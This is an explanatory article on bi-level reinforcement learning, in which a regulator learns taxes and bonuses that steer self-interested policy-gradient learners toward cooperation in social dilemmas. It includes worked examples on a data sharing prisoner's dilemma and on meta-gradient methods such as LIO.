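# Bi-level reinforcement learning: a regulator that learns incentives for other learners

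## The two loops and the problem they are meant to solve

Bi-level reinforcement learning is a method for designing taxes, payments and other incentives by trial and error, usually in simulation. One program, the regulator, sets the incentives. Other programs, the learners, practise under those incentives until each does well for itself. The regulator then measures how all the learners did and adjusts the incentives, and the learners adapt again. The learners' repeated updates form the inner loop, and the regulator's less frequent updates form the outer loop. Many researchers call the regulator the leader, planner, principal or incentive designer, and call the learners followers.

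The regulator tries to maximize social welfare, a single number computed from everyone's outcomes. The simplest formula is the average of all the learners' rewards, which will do for now.

### How a single learner improves

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, collects rewards and becomes more likely to repeat what paid. At each step the learner is in some state and picks an action. Its policy, written $\pi(a \mid s, \theta)$, is the probability of picking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters, typically the weights of a neural network. The environment answers with a number, the reward, and a new state. The return is the sum of rewards from step $t$ onward, with later ones counting for less:

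$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1.

To improve, the learner should move $\theta$ in the direction that raises its expected return. That direction is the policy gradient. The trouble, as Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, explains, is that the learner has no formula for its expected return that it could differentiate, because the return depends on how the environment behaves. It can only act and see what happens. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave a family of update rules that work anyway, under the name REINFORCE. In modern notation, the learner plays out an episode and then, for every step $t$ of it, makes the update

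$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\gamma^t\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi(A_t \mid S_t, \theta).$$

The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the action just taken more probable in that state. The learner moves its parameters in that direction by an amount proportional to the return that followed, scaled by the step size $\alpha$. Actions that preceded high returns therefore become more likely than actions that preceded low ones.

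A small example shows why this works and why it is noisy. Suppose a learner has one parameter $\theta$, where a larger $\theta$ favours action A over action B, and it currently picks each with probability one half. A pays 5, B pays 1, and the step size is 0.1. For the standard two-action policy, the last factor is +0.5 after A and −0.5 after B. So drawing A moves the parameter by 0.1 × 5 × 0.5 = +0.25, and drawing B moves it by 0.1 × 1 × (−0.5) = −0.05. The average is +0.10, which is exactly the step size times the true slope of expected reward. Williams proved that the average update always lies along the gradient when all parameters share one step size. But a single update can go the wrong way, as it does here whenever the learner draws B. Subtracting a baseline from the return reduces this noise. With a baseline of 3, the average reward, both draws move the parameter by +0.10 and the noise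 disappears. In real problems some noise remains, and it is a large part of what makes policy gradients slow.

### Several learners at once

A Markov game puts several such learners in one environment. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each learner, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and all the learners' actions, and a separate reward function for each learner. Often each learner observes only part of the state. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per learner, in which no learner can gain by changing only its own policy.

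Nothing guarantees that a Nash equilibrium is good for anyone. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, a Markov game with a single state, here with the payoffs that Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use (the row player's payoff comes first):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
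| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

$R$ is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), $P$ is the punishment for mutual defection (1), $T$ is the temptation payoff for defecting on a cooperator (4), and $S$ is the sucker's payoff (0). Leibo and colleagues count a game like this as a social dilemma when $R > P$, $R > S$, $2R > T + S$, and players have at least one of two temptations to defect, greed ($T > R$) or fear ($P > S$). The prisoner's dilemma has both.

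Suppose two policy-gradient learners play single rounds of this game. If the other player cooperates with probability $q$, cooperating earns $3q$ on average and defecting earns $3q + 1$. Defecting is better by exactly 1, whatever $q$ is, so each learner's gradient always points towards defection. Both end up defecting and earn 1 each, when mutual cooperation would have earned them 3 each. This happens even though neither has made a mistake or failed to learn, because each learner's gradient leaves out its effect on the other player's payoff. A learner that switches from defecting to cooperating loses 1 but raises its partner's payoff by 3, so total welfare rises by 2.

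Repeating the game can encourage cooperation because a player can punish defection later, but ordinary learners mostly fail to discover this. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) compares them with learners that take each other's learning into account. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the ordinary learners ended up defecting in every state. They learn independently, treating one another as part of the environment, so their algorithms don't account for the possibility that cooperating now will lead the other player to learn to cooperate.

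The same tension appears in games where cooperating takes a series of actions rather than a single choice. In the Gathering game of Leibo and colleagues, two players collect apples that grow back after a delay. Each player can also fire a beam at the other, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. Hitting a rival earns no reward in itself. After 40 million steps of training, the learners fired often when apples were scarce and removal lasted long, and much less when apples were plentiful.

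Language models absorb many human manners, but standard reinforcement learning can still lead them to greedy play. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open-source models this way in three two-player dilemmas, including one where the players could exchange messages before dividing coins. The models started with cooperative habits, but average rewards converged to the level of greedy play in all three games. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis and Leibo (2026) had language models write strategies as code and let populations imitate whichever strategies earned more. Larger groups settled into selfish, low-welfare equilibria. This is only indirect evidence that adding learners makes the problem worse, because the populations changed through imitation rather than reinforcement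 learning.

### A regulator that can only change payoffs

One remedy is to build better learners. Piche and colleagues do this with some success, using an update rule that includes the partner's gains. But every owner who wants the benefit has to adopt the rule, and training requires access to the other agents' reward information. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) consider a less convenient setting, where separate, self-interested parties train their own agents and then release them into a shared environment. Nobody can rewrite those agents or choose their actions, but a central body can change the rewards for those actions.

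That is enough in the small game above. Suppose a regulator fines each defection by an amount $f$. The advantage of defecting falls from 1 to $1 - f$, so any fine above 1 reverses both learners' gradients. Once both cooperate, the regulator collects nothing. Yang and colleagues note that a simpler scheme, paying everyone the average of all incomes, leads to low productivity. A worker who bears the whole effort but keeps only a small share of the extra income has little reason to work.

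Algebra finds the right fine here because the payoffs fit in a table. A Markov game played by neural networks has no such table, and the regulator may not know what the learners are after. Hence the idea of letting the regulator learn too. Let $\phi$ be the parameters of its incentive rule and $\theta_i$ those of learner $i$'s policy. The problem is then

$$\max_{\phi}\; W(\phi, \theta^*) - C(\phi)$$

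$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta_i^* \in \arg\max_{\theta_i}\; J_i(\theta_i, \theta_{-i}^*;\, \phi)\quad \text{for every learner } i.$$

$W$ is expected discounted welfare and $C$ is the cost of the incentives. $J_i$ is learner $i$'s own expected return, including taxes and payments, and $\theta_{-i}^*$ denotes the other learners' policies. The top line is the regulator's problem. The constraint contains an optimisation problem for each learner, hence the name "bi-level". Changing $\phi$ affects welfare mainly through its effect on $\theta^*$.

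The obvious way to attack this is to nest one learning process inside another, as Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2021), in *Data sharing games*, do with a tax-setting regulator and two taxpayers. In outline:

```
 1  initialise regulator parameters φ and learner parameters θ_1 ... θ_n
 2  repeat:                                          # outer loop
 3      hold the incentive rule fixed at φ
 4      repeat K times:                              # inner loop
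 5          play; pay each learner its reward plus its incentive
 6          for each i: θ_i ← θ_i + α · estimate of ∇ J_i
 7      play again with the adapted learners
 8      measure their welfare W and the incentive cost C
 9      φ ← φ + β · estimate of ∇ (W − C)
10  until W − C stops rising
```

Line 6 can be plain REINFORCE. A regulator built this way needs no model of the learners' motives; Gallego and colleagues' version only has to observe the learners' actions and score the result. Lines 4 and 9 are the hard parts. In line 4, $K$ should be large enough for the learners to adapt, but every extra round takes more computation. The gradient in line 9 should capture how the learners would have adapted to slightly different incentives, which the play in line 7 does not directly reveal.

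Uneven learning speeds are common in reinforcement learning. Many single learners train a second network, the critic, to estimate how well the current policy will do, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends letting the critic learn faster than the policy so that its estimates stay up to date. A regulator updates more slowly than the learners it regulates for much the same reason. It should judge a tax by the behaviour the tax produces, and that behaviour takes time to appear.

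### Commitment, and commitment to a rule

The nested loops search for what game theory calls a Stackelberg equilibrium. *Oracles & Followers* (Gerstgrasser and Parkes, 2023) introduces the idea with the game known as the battle of the sexes. Two people want to have dinner together, but one prefers restaurant A and the other restaurant B. Eating together gives happiness 2 to the person who prefers that restaurant and 1 to the other, while eating apart gives both 0. There are two pure Nash equilibria (equilibria without randomising), both at A or both at B, and nothing in the game selects between them. Now suppose the person who prefers A can commit to going there no matter what. The other person gets 1 by going to A and 0 by going to B, and so goes to A. This is the only outcome left, and it is the one the committed player likes best. It depends on the commitment being real, because if the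 other diner suspects a bluff, the game has two equilibria again.

A best response is a policy that earns a player the most, given what the others do. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a policy that earns it the most once the followers have best-responded, and the followers play those best responses. This definition nests the followers' maximisation inside the leader's. Gerstgrasser and Parkes observe that this directly suggests the nested loops, in which the followers train to convergence every time the leader changes its policy.

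The definition is incomplete when followers have several best responses. In the fining example, a fine of exactly 1 leaves both players indifferent between cooperating and defecting. In a *strong* Stackelberg equilibrium the followers break such ties in the leader's favour, and in a *weak* one they break them against it. Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, adopt the strong version for a leader that pays followers to change their behaviour. That seems optimistic for a regulator facing strangers, though paying slightly more than the minimum can often break the tie in its favour. Wei and colleagues also assume that no follower's actions affect another follower's situation. Where followers do affect one another, as taxpayers in one economy would, each incentive rule creates a new game among them, which may have several equilibria. Gerstgrasser and Parkes handle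 this by including the procedure that produces the followers' response in the definition.

Tax policy also requires the leader to commit to more than a single action such as "I am going to restaurant A". Suppose the fine in the prisoner's dilemma were replaced with a flat charge of 2 on each player, regardless of behaviour. Every payoff would drop by 2, but defecting would still be better by 1, so the players would behave as they did without the fine. The fine worked because it depended on what the player did. In a *reverse* Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a function from the followers' behaviour to its own decision, such as a tax schedule rather than a fixed tax bill, and the followers then choose knowing that function. Yang and colleagues use this form for incentive design and point out that it is hard to solve even when everything is linear.

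The lever need not be money, either. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) covers leaders that adjust how the environment itself works, or act inside it as players, while anticipating a follower's best response. (A hypergradient is the leader's gradient computed through the point at which the follower has finished adapting.)

### Where the idea came from

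The leader-follower model dates from 1934, when the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described markets in which one firm fixes its output first and a rival adjusts. Control theorists began designing incentives for such followers in the 1970s and early 1980s, and Wei and colleagues trace their formulation to papers from 1973, 1981 and 1984. Meanwhile, economists were developing mechanism design, the theory of choosing rules that lead self-interested participants to a good result. Roger Myerson's 1981 work on auctions was a landmark in the field, much of which is about getting people to report truthfully what something is worth to them. The work that followed obtained exact answers by making strong simplifications, such as linear costs or a single round of play. From about 2018, researchers began to train the leader's policy instead, at first against followers with fixed, hand-written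 rules. The AI Economist of 2020 used reinforcement learning on both levels, training a tax planner together with its simulated taxpayers. Yang and colleagues built on it but set truthful reporting aside, because their incentives keep changing the rewards that define what each agent prefers, so the agents have no fixed private preferences to report.

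## A worked example: taxing two learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

The game that Gallego and colleagues give their regulator is small enough to solve by hand, so the tax it ought to find can be compared with what it achieved. One player is a citizen who supplies personal data. The other is a "dominant data owner", such as Google or a government, which uses the data. The citizen cooperates by selling accurate data and defects by selling false data or none. The data owner cooperates by paying for the data and protecting it, and defects by failing to do either. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma (the citizen's comes first):

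| | Owner cooperates | Owner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Citizen cooperates** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **Citizen defects** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the earlier notation, $T=6$, $R=5$, $P=1$ and $S=0$. Whatever the other player does, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 5. Welfare is the average of the two payoffs, so it is 5 when both cooperate, 3 when one does and 1 when neither does.

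Gallego and colleagues first tried the game without a regulator. They gave the citizen a memory of the previous round and had the data owner play tit for tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. The pair reached the maximum welfare of 5, but welfare fell sharply when the citizen acted at random 70% of the time. An owner that sometimes cooperated regardless of the citizen's last move recovered about half a unit, but if it did this too often, the citizen learned to exploit it.

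The learners in the regulator experiments are simpler. Each has two adjustable numbers, one per action, which together determine a single probability of cooperating. These learners can't react to the previous round, so they can't play tit for tat. Repeating the game only gives them more practice at the one-round game, and any cooperation has to come from the regulator's incentives.

### The tax that makes cooperation pay

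The regulator takes a fraction $x$ of each player's payoff, pools the money and returns half of the pool to each. If player $i$ earns $r_i$ before tax and the other player earns $r_j$, player $i$ ends up with

$$\tilde r_i = r_i - x r_i + \tfrac{x}{2}(r_i + r_j) = \left(1 - \tfrac{x}{2}\right) r_i + \tfrac{x}{2}\, r_j.$$

When both players do the same thing, each gets back what it paid. The tax changes the payoffs only when one cooperates and the other defects. The lone cooperator earns nothing but receives half of the tax on the defector's 6, which is $3x$. The defector keeps $6 - 3x$.

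| | Owner cooperates | Owner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Citizen cooperates** | 5, 5 | $3x$, $6-3x$ |
| **Citizen defects** | $6-3x$, $3x$ | 1, 1 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 5 and defecting earns $6-3x$, so cooperating earns $3x-1$ more. Against a defector, cooperating earns $3x$ and defecting earns 1, so the difference is the same. Whatever the other player does, each player therefore does better by cooperating if the tax rate is above 1/3 and by defecting if it is below 1/3.

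Now suppose one learner cooperates with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$. The first learner's expected after-tax payoff $J$, and average welfare $W$, are

$$J = 1 + (3x-1)\,p + (5-3x)\,q, \qquad W = 1 + 2(p+q).$$

The tax rate cancels out of the formula for welfare because the tax only moves money between the players. The tax can therefore raise welfare only by changing how they behave, which is why a regulator that follows the ordinary policy gradient can miss a good tax.

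Neither of these formulas is in the paper, though both follow from its payoffs. In an appendix, Gallego and colleagues instead work out thresholds for general payoffs in the one-round game. Cooperating pays against a defector when $x > 2(P-S)/T$, and against a cooperator when $x > 2(1-R/T)$. If the first number is smaller than the second, tax rates between them lead one player to cooperate and the other to defect. With the payoffs in the experiments, both numbers are 1/3 and there is no such range. (The appendix taxes only defectors, but that makes no difference here, because a lone cooperator has no income to tax.)

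The players could also set up this arrangement themselves if they can sign binding contracts. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) study players who agree in advance to swap fixed shares of their rewards. They ask how large a share each player can keep while cooperation remains the best choice whatever the others do. With two players, a tax of $x$ is the same as keeping $1-x/2$. In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, the limit is 3/4, or a tax of 1/2. In the data sharing game, it is 5/6, or a tax of only 1/3, because a cooperator gives up 1 to provide 5, rather than 1 to provide 3.

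Gallego and colleagues point out that their scheme extends to more players if the regulator splits the pool into more shares. That is true, but the required tax rises. Suppose there are $n$ learners, and cooperating still costs 1 and gives the others 5 in total. A learner that cooperates loses $1-x$ of its own after-tax income. Total income rises by 4, so the pool grows by $4x$, and the learner gets $1/n$ of that back. Cooperating pays when

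$$\frac{4x}{n} > 1-x, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad x > \frac{n}{n+4}.$$

The threshold is 1/3 for two learners, 1/2 for four and about 71% for ten. Neither regulator in the paper can charge more than 50%, so neither could make cooperation more rewarding than defection with four or more learners.

Larger games with neural-network learners seem to need high tax rates too. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, first trained learners to be selfish, then made them share more and more of their rewards until total reward stopped improving. In one game, seven learners pick apples from patches that never regrow once stripped bare. They could keep between 29% and 33% of their own rewards, which corresponds to a tax of roughly 80%. In another seven-player game, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and the equivalent tax was roughly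 85%. These estimates come from five training runs per game and depend on the learning algorithm as well as the incentives. In a third game, about gathering mushrooms, sharing rewards slightly reduced welfare. Selfish players already did better in the long run by cooperating in that game, so there was no real dilemma for a tax to fix.

### What the two regulators achieved

Each experiment lasted 1,000 iterations. The learners updated their policies after every iteration and the regulator updated its own every 50, so it made only 20 updates. Gallego and colleagues tested two regulator designs. One chose a tax rate of 0, 15%, 30% or 50%. The other could choose any rate between 0 and 50%. It drew a number $d$ from a normal distribution with an adjustable mean and a standard deviation of 0.05, then set the tax rate to $0.5/(1+e^{-d})$. The researchers ran each design five times and ran the game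 without a regulator for comparison.

Without a regulator, both learners ended up defecting and welfare fell towards 1. With the four-rate regulator, they reached the same outcome much more slowly. The continuous regulator prevented the collapse, and welfare levelled off at around 3, well below 5.

The printed algorithm contains an error in its inner update, where the learners follow the gradient of their *untaxed* rewards. If they did, the tax would have no effect on them, and the regulated runs would look like the unregulated ones. The runs look quite different, so the formula must be meant to contain the after-tax reward. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Gallego Alcalá, 2021), a doctoral thesis covering the same experiments, repeats the formula unchanged.

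The gain $3x-1$ explains much of the four-rate result. A policy-gradient learner changes its log-odds of cooperating, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, at a rate proportional to

$$p(1-p)(3x-1).$$

Since this is linear in $x$, only the average tax matters when the rate varies from round to round. Of the four rates, only 50% is above the threshold. A regulator that picks all four equally often charges 23.75% on average, which makes the gain from cooperating −0.29, compared with −1 without a tax. The learners still move towards defection, but about three and a half times more slowly. To move them towards cooperation, the regulator would have to choose the 50% rate more than about 52% of the time, if it chose the other three equally often.

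The regulator also has to find the right rate reasonably early, because the factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when a learner cooperates half the time and shrinks as the learner settles on one action. Even under a constant 50% tax, climbing from 5% cooperation back to 50% would take twice as long as the untaxed fall from 50% to 5%. A regulator that finds the right rate late may therefore have raised cooperation only slightly by iteration 1,000.

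The continuous regulator's result is harder to interpret. Gallego and colleagues say that it did better because it can make better use of gradient information. That may be right, but 3 is also exactly the welfare of two learners who each cooperate half the time, as they would at the start if they initially favoured neither action. Only a fixed tax of 1/3 would keep them there, since a higher tax would move them towards full cooperation and a lower one towards full defection. The tax may have stayed so close to 1/3 that the learners hardly changed in 1,000 iterations, or some runs may have moved towards cooperation and others towards defection, giving an average near 3. In either case, levelling off near 3 isn't evidence that the regulator had found a good tax.

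The regulator would have had trouble finding one by exploring. When the mean of $d$ is 0, the tax rate is 25%, and the mean has to rise to about 0.69 for the rate to reach 1/3. Random variation in $d$ around 0 moves the rate by only about 0.6 percentage points, and the regulator must use the resulting slight differences in welfare to decide which way to move the mean. It has 20 updates to do this.

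Moving money between the players can be enough, though. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, trained a regulator that rewards or punishes players according to their actions and predicts how they will update in response. They used the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, which needs a higher tax than the data sharing game. Even when the regulator could only redistribute rewards, mutual cooperation reached 91.4%. The regulator had more freedom than a tax collector, since it could set a different transfer for each combination of actions.

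### Adding a bonus for mutual cooperation

Gallego and colleagues then let the regulator pay each player a bonus $I$ whenever both cooperate. Unlike the tax, the bonus adds new money to the game. They still treat 5 as the best possible welfare, so their measure seems to leave out both the bonus's value to the players and its cost to whoever funds it. The regulator paid the bonus for the first 500 iterations and then stopped, while the tax continued to the end.

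With the tax in place, larger bonuses produced higher welfare, and a bonus of 1 brought the players close to full cooperation. They kept cooperating after the payments stopped. Without the tax, welfare declined during the run, even with the largest bonuses tested. Gallego and colleagues conclude that the tax and the bonus reinforce each other.

A learner receives the bonus only if its partner also cooperates, which happens with probability $q$. The gain from cooperating therefore becomes

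$$3x - 1 + Iq.$$

With no tax, this is $Iq - 1$. A bonus of 1 or less can't make it positive, because $q$ is at most 1. At $I=1$, a player whose partner always cooperates is indifferent, since it gets 6 either way, but if the partner ever defects, defecting is better. As the partner cooperates less, the expected bonus shrinks and the incentive to defect grows.

A tax that is too low to make cooperating worthwhile alone can do so when combined with a bonus. At a 25% tax, the gain from cooperating without a bonus is −0.25, and a bonus of 1 outweighs this loss if the partner cooperates more than a quarter of the time. The table gives the value that $q$ must exceed for cooperating to give the higher payoff.

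| Tax rate | No bonus | Bonus of 0.5 | Bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never pays | never pays | never pays |
| 25% | never pays | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 30% | never pays | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 50% | always pays | always pays | always pays |

Two undecided learners, each with $q = 0.5$, are likely to benefit from a 25% tax and a bonus of 1. The same combination would fail if their cooperation had already fallen to 10%.

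In the middle rows, the bonus turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Each player wants to cooperate if the other is likely to and to defect otherwise, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Gallego and colleagues' appendix gives two conditions for mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium, which for these payoffs are $x > 1/3$ and $x > (1-I)/3$, but only the second is necessary. It ensures that neither player wants to defect against a cooperating partner. The first ensures that cooperating is better even against a defector, which also rules out mutual defection as an equilibrium.

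### Whether cooperation outlasts the bonus

When the bonus ends, the gain from cooperating returns to $3x-1$. Cooperation is stable if the regulator has raised the tax above 1/3 by then; otherwise, both learners have an incentive to defect again. Gallego and colleagues report that the players kept cooperating for 500 iterations, which is consistent with either case. They plot welfare but not the tax rate, so their results don't show which case occurred.

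It fits both because a decline from a high level of cooperation would be very slow at first. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, analyse why standard policy-gradient learners adapt slowly. These learners scale the update for each action by how often they currently take it, so an action that has become rare takes a long time to recover, even when it has become the better choice. In one of the paper's examples, a learner is rewarded for matching its opponent's coin. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds, then tails. By the switch, the learner is nearly certain to play heads, and it adapts slowly. A learner that cooperates 95% of the time has the same difficulty learning that defection now earns a higher reward.

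The rate formula shows how slow this could be in the data sharing game. Learners taxed at 25% who start at 95% cooperation would slip only to about 93% in the time untaxed learners take to fall from 50% to 5%. Welfare would fall from 4.80 to about 4.72, which would be easy to miss on a noisy plot. These figures assume the same step size throughout and ignore sampling noise. But 25% is below the threshold, so those learners would end up defecting given enough time.

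Baumann and colleagues ran a more demanding test by switching off all of their regulator's incentives and letting the learners continue for another 4,000 rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation fell from 98.7% to 0.48%, which shows that learners can cooperate almost all the time and still return to defection once defection earns them more again. This doesn't refute Gallego and colleagues' finding, because the regulator in their experiment kept collecting the tax. In a stag hunt, where players do best to cooperate with a cooperating partner, mutual cooperation stayed above 99% without the incentives. Cooperation in the data sharing game should last in the same way if the tax is above 1/3, but with a tax of 25%, the regulator would have to keep paying the bonus to prevent cooperation from slowly declining.

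## What the regulator's gradient has to measure

A tax immediately changes what the learners earn, but it changes what they do only after they learn from it. In the data sharing game, average welfare depends only on the learners' probabilities of cooperating, $p$ and $q$, so if the learners stop updating, every tax rate $x$ produces the same expected welfare.

That leaves an ordinary policy-gradient regulator with nothing to learn from. Its policy $\pi_R(x\mid\phi)$ gives the probability of each tax rate, and REINFORCE moves $\phi$ in proportion to welfare times $\nabla_\phi \ln \pi_R$. With the learners fixed, welfare is independent of the rate drawn, so the average splits in two:

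$$\mathbb{E}\big[W\,\nabla_\phi \ln \pi_R(x\mid\phi)\big] = \mathbb{E}[W]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\phi \ln \pi_R(x\mid\phi)\big] = 0.$$

The last average is always zero because the probabilities of the tax rates add up to 1, so any increase in one rate's probability is offset by an equal total decrease in the others.

If the four-rate regulator picks each rate a quarter of the time and welfare averages 3, drawing the 50% rate raises that rate's parameter by 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 on average, before scaling by the step size. Drawing any other rate lowers it by 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. On average, one draw in four raises the parameter and three lower it, so the expected change is zero. Individual updates still move the parameter, but they are pure noise, and collecting more data only brings their average closer to zero. Baumann and colleagues make the same point about any planner that only hands out rewards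 and punishments. Welfare doesn't depend directly on the planner's parameters, so its direct gradient is zero.

The regulator in the data sharing game gets a learning signal only because its learners keep updating, 50 times between one regulator update and the next. A tax charged in the first of those rounds can change behaviour in the other 49, so a regulator that credits each tax with the welfare of later rounds gets a useful gradient. If it credited each tax only with the welfare of the same round, its expected gradient would be zero again. Gallego and colleagues don't say how they credit the welfare earned during those 50 rounds, but their formula contains a discounted sum of future welfare, which suggests that later rounds count.

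### How strong the signal is

The signal is easy to calculate for a regulator that looks one learner update ahead. Give each learner a single parameter, its log-odds of cooperating (also called its logit), and a step size $h$. One expected update moves the first learner's logit by

$$\Delta\theta = h\,p(1-p)(3x-1).$$

Raising the tax rate by a small amount $dx$ therefore adds $3h\,p(1-p)\,dx$ to the logit. A small increase in the logit raises the probability of cooperating by $p(1-p)$ times as much, and welfare, which is $1+2(p+q)$, rises by twice the increase in that probability. Multiplying these effects, and adding the same expression for the second learner, gives

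$$\frac{dW_{\text{next}}}{dx} \approx 6h\Big([p(1-p)]^2 + [q(1-q)]^2\Big).$$

This holds when $h$ is small enough that one update barely changes $p$ and $q$. (Gallego and colleagues' learners have two logits each, which makes their log-odds move twice as fast and turns the 6 into a 12.)

The gradient is $0.75h$ when both learners cooperate half the time, but only about $0.005h$, roughly 160 times smaller, when both cooperate 2% of the time. The factor $p(1-p)$ enters twice because a learner that has nearly settled on defection barely responds to the tax, and its response barely changes how often it cooperates. A regulator that reacts late therefore has almost no gradient to follow, even though a high tax would still be the right policy.

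Suppose the regulator can only compare scores. With $h = 0.1$, it tries a 25% tax and a 35% tax and measures welfare in one round after one learner update. If the learners cooperate half the time, the higher tax raises expected welfare by 0.0075. Welfare in a single round is 1, 3 or 5, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The regulator would need about 70,000 trials of each rate to make the difference as large as one standard error. If the learners cooperate only 2% of the time, it would need about 150 million.

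### Differentiating through the learners' update

A regulator that knows how the learners update can calculate much of this effect instead of searching for it in noisy scores. Baumann and colleagues' planner assumes that each learner will take one gradient step on its total reward $J_i$, incentives included, and it maximises welfare after that step. To first order, its gradient is

$$\sum_i h\,\big(\nabla_\phi \nabla_{\theta_i} J_i\big)^{\!\top}\, \nabla_{\theta_i} W.$$

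The mixed derivative $\nabla_\phi\nabla_{\theta_i} J_i$ measures how a change in the incentives would alter learner $i$'s update. The welfare slope $\nabla_{\theta_i} W$ measures how a change in that learner's policy would alter welfare. In the taxed game, these derivatives are $3p(1-p)$ and $2p(1-p)$ respectively, which gives the formula above.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner starts by rewarding cooperation, which requires little total reward while cooperation is rare. Once the players mostly cooperate, it switches to punishing the occasional defection, which then requires smaller incentives in total than rewarding every act of cooperation. The rule also produced cooperation in a ten-player version of the game.

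These results used exact payoffs, though. Estimating the derivatives from sampled play adds noise, even when the formula is right. When the planner had to do this, mutual cooperation in the two-player game fell from 98.7% to 61.3%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The planner's average intervention also grew from 0.77 to 3.31 per round.

Two years later, *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li et al., 2020) applied a similar idea to longer games and neural-network learners. Its method, LIO, has no central regulator. Each agent learns an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function, which rewards other agents based on their actions. Standard reinforcement learning is poorly suited to training "give a reward" as just another action, because it credits an action with rewards from the same episode, while an incentive usually takes many episodes to change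 the recipient's behaviour.

LIO also differs from Baumann and colleagues' planner in its timing. The planner predicts the effect of an update before the learners make it. LIO waits for the update and then measures how the changed learners behave. Written for a central regulator, the procedure is:

1. The learners play an episode under the current incentives.
2. Each learner updates its policy from that episode, $\hat\theta_i = \theta_i + h\sum_t \nabla_{\theta_i}\ln\pi_i(a_t\mid s_t)\,G_t(\phi)$, where the return $G_t$ includes the incentives.
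3. The updated learners play a fresh episode, and the regulator measures welfare.
4. The regulator uses the chain rule to trace that welfare back through the update to its own parameters.

The resulting gradient is the meta-gradient:

$$\nabla_\phi W(\hat\theta) = \sum_i \big(\nabla_\phi \hat\theta_i\big)^{\!\top}\, \nabla_{\hat\theta_i} W(\hat\theta), \qquad \nabla_\phi\hat\theta_i = h\sum_t \nabla_{\theta_i}\ln\pi_i(a_t\mid s_t)\,\big(\nabla_\phi G_t\big)^{\!\top}.$$

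The welfare slope $\nabla_{\hat\theta_i}W$ is an ordinary policy gradient, except that it uses everyone's welfare in place of the learner's own reward. The regulator estimates it from the fresh episode. The sensitivity $\nabla_\phi\hat\theta_i$ comes from the earlier episode and measures how the learner's update would have changed under slightly different incentives. Only the incentives in $G_t$ depend on $\phi$, so the regulator doesn't need a formula for how the environment works. If incentives are costly, the regulator also subtracts the gradient of their cost.

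In the data sharing game, the regulator calculates how the tax rate affects each learner's update. Suppose both learners cooperate half the time, and in one round the citizen cooperates while the data owner defects. The citizen receives $3x$ after tax and its logit rises by $0.5h \times 3x$. The owner receives $6-3x$ and its logit falls by $0.5h \times (6-3x)$. The derivative of each logit change with respect to the tax rate is $+1.5h$, because a higher tax strengthens the citizen's push towards cooperation and weakens the owner's push towards defection. When both make the same choice, their payoffs don't depend on the tax, so the derivative is zero. The learners choose differently in half of all rounds, so the average sensitivity is $0.75h$ per learner. Fresh play gives an average welfare slope of 0.5 per learner, so the regulator's gradient is $2 \times 0.75h \times 0.5 = 0.75h$, as before.

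Fresh play matters here because the regulator's average gradient would be zero if it estimated both quantities from the same single round. Only mixed rounds have a nonzero sensitivity, and welfare is 3 in all of them, whichever player cooperated. The contributions from rounds where a learner cooperates therefore cancel those from rounds where it defects. Larger batches shrink this error. Yang and colleagues tested a version of LIO that reused one episode for both purposes, reweighting it to account for the changed policy. The agent giving incentives earned less, its results varied more, and it gave larger incentives than it needed to.

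Yang and colleagues also prove that two LIO agents with exact gradients reach mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In their proof, the pressure to raise the payment for cooperation stays constant, however rarely the partner cooperates. It doesn't vanish like the signal above because the learners adjust the probability of cooperating directly, so the factor $p(1-p)$ never appears. The factor returns when policies output logits, as neural-network policies usually do, including those in LIO's experiments.

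### Escape Room and Cleanup

In the small game Escape Room, a player earns 10 points by leaving through a door, but the door opens only if enough other players pull a lever. Each player who pulls it loses 1 point and gains nothing in return, so ordinary learners do badly, either staying where they are or going to the door when it is closed. The best possible total is 9 with two players, one of whom must pull the lever, and 8 with three players, two of whom must pull it. LIO came close to both totals in 20 runs. Policy-gradient learners with reward-giving actions sometimes succeeded, but their results varied widely between runs.

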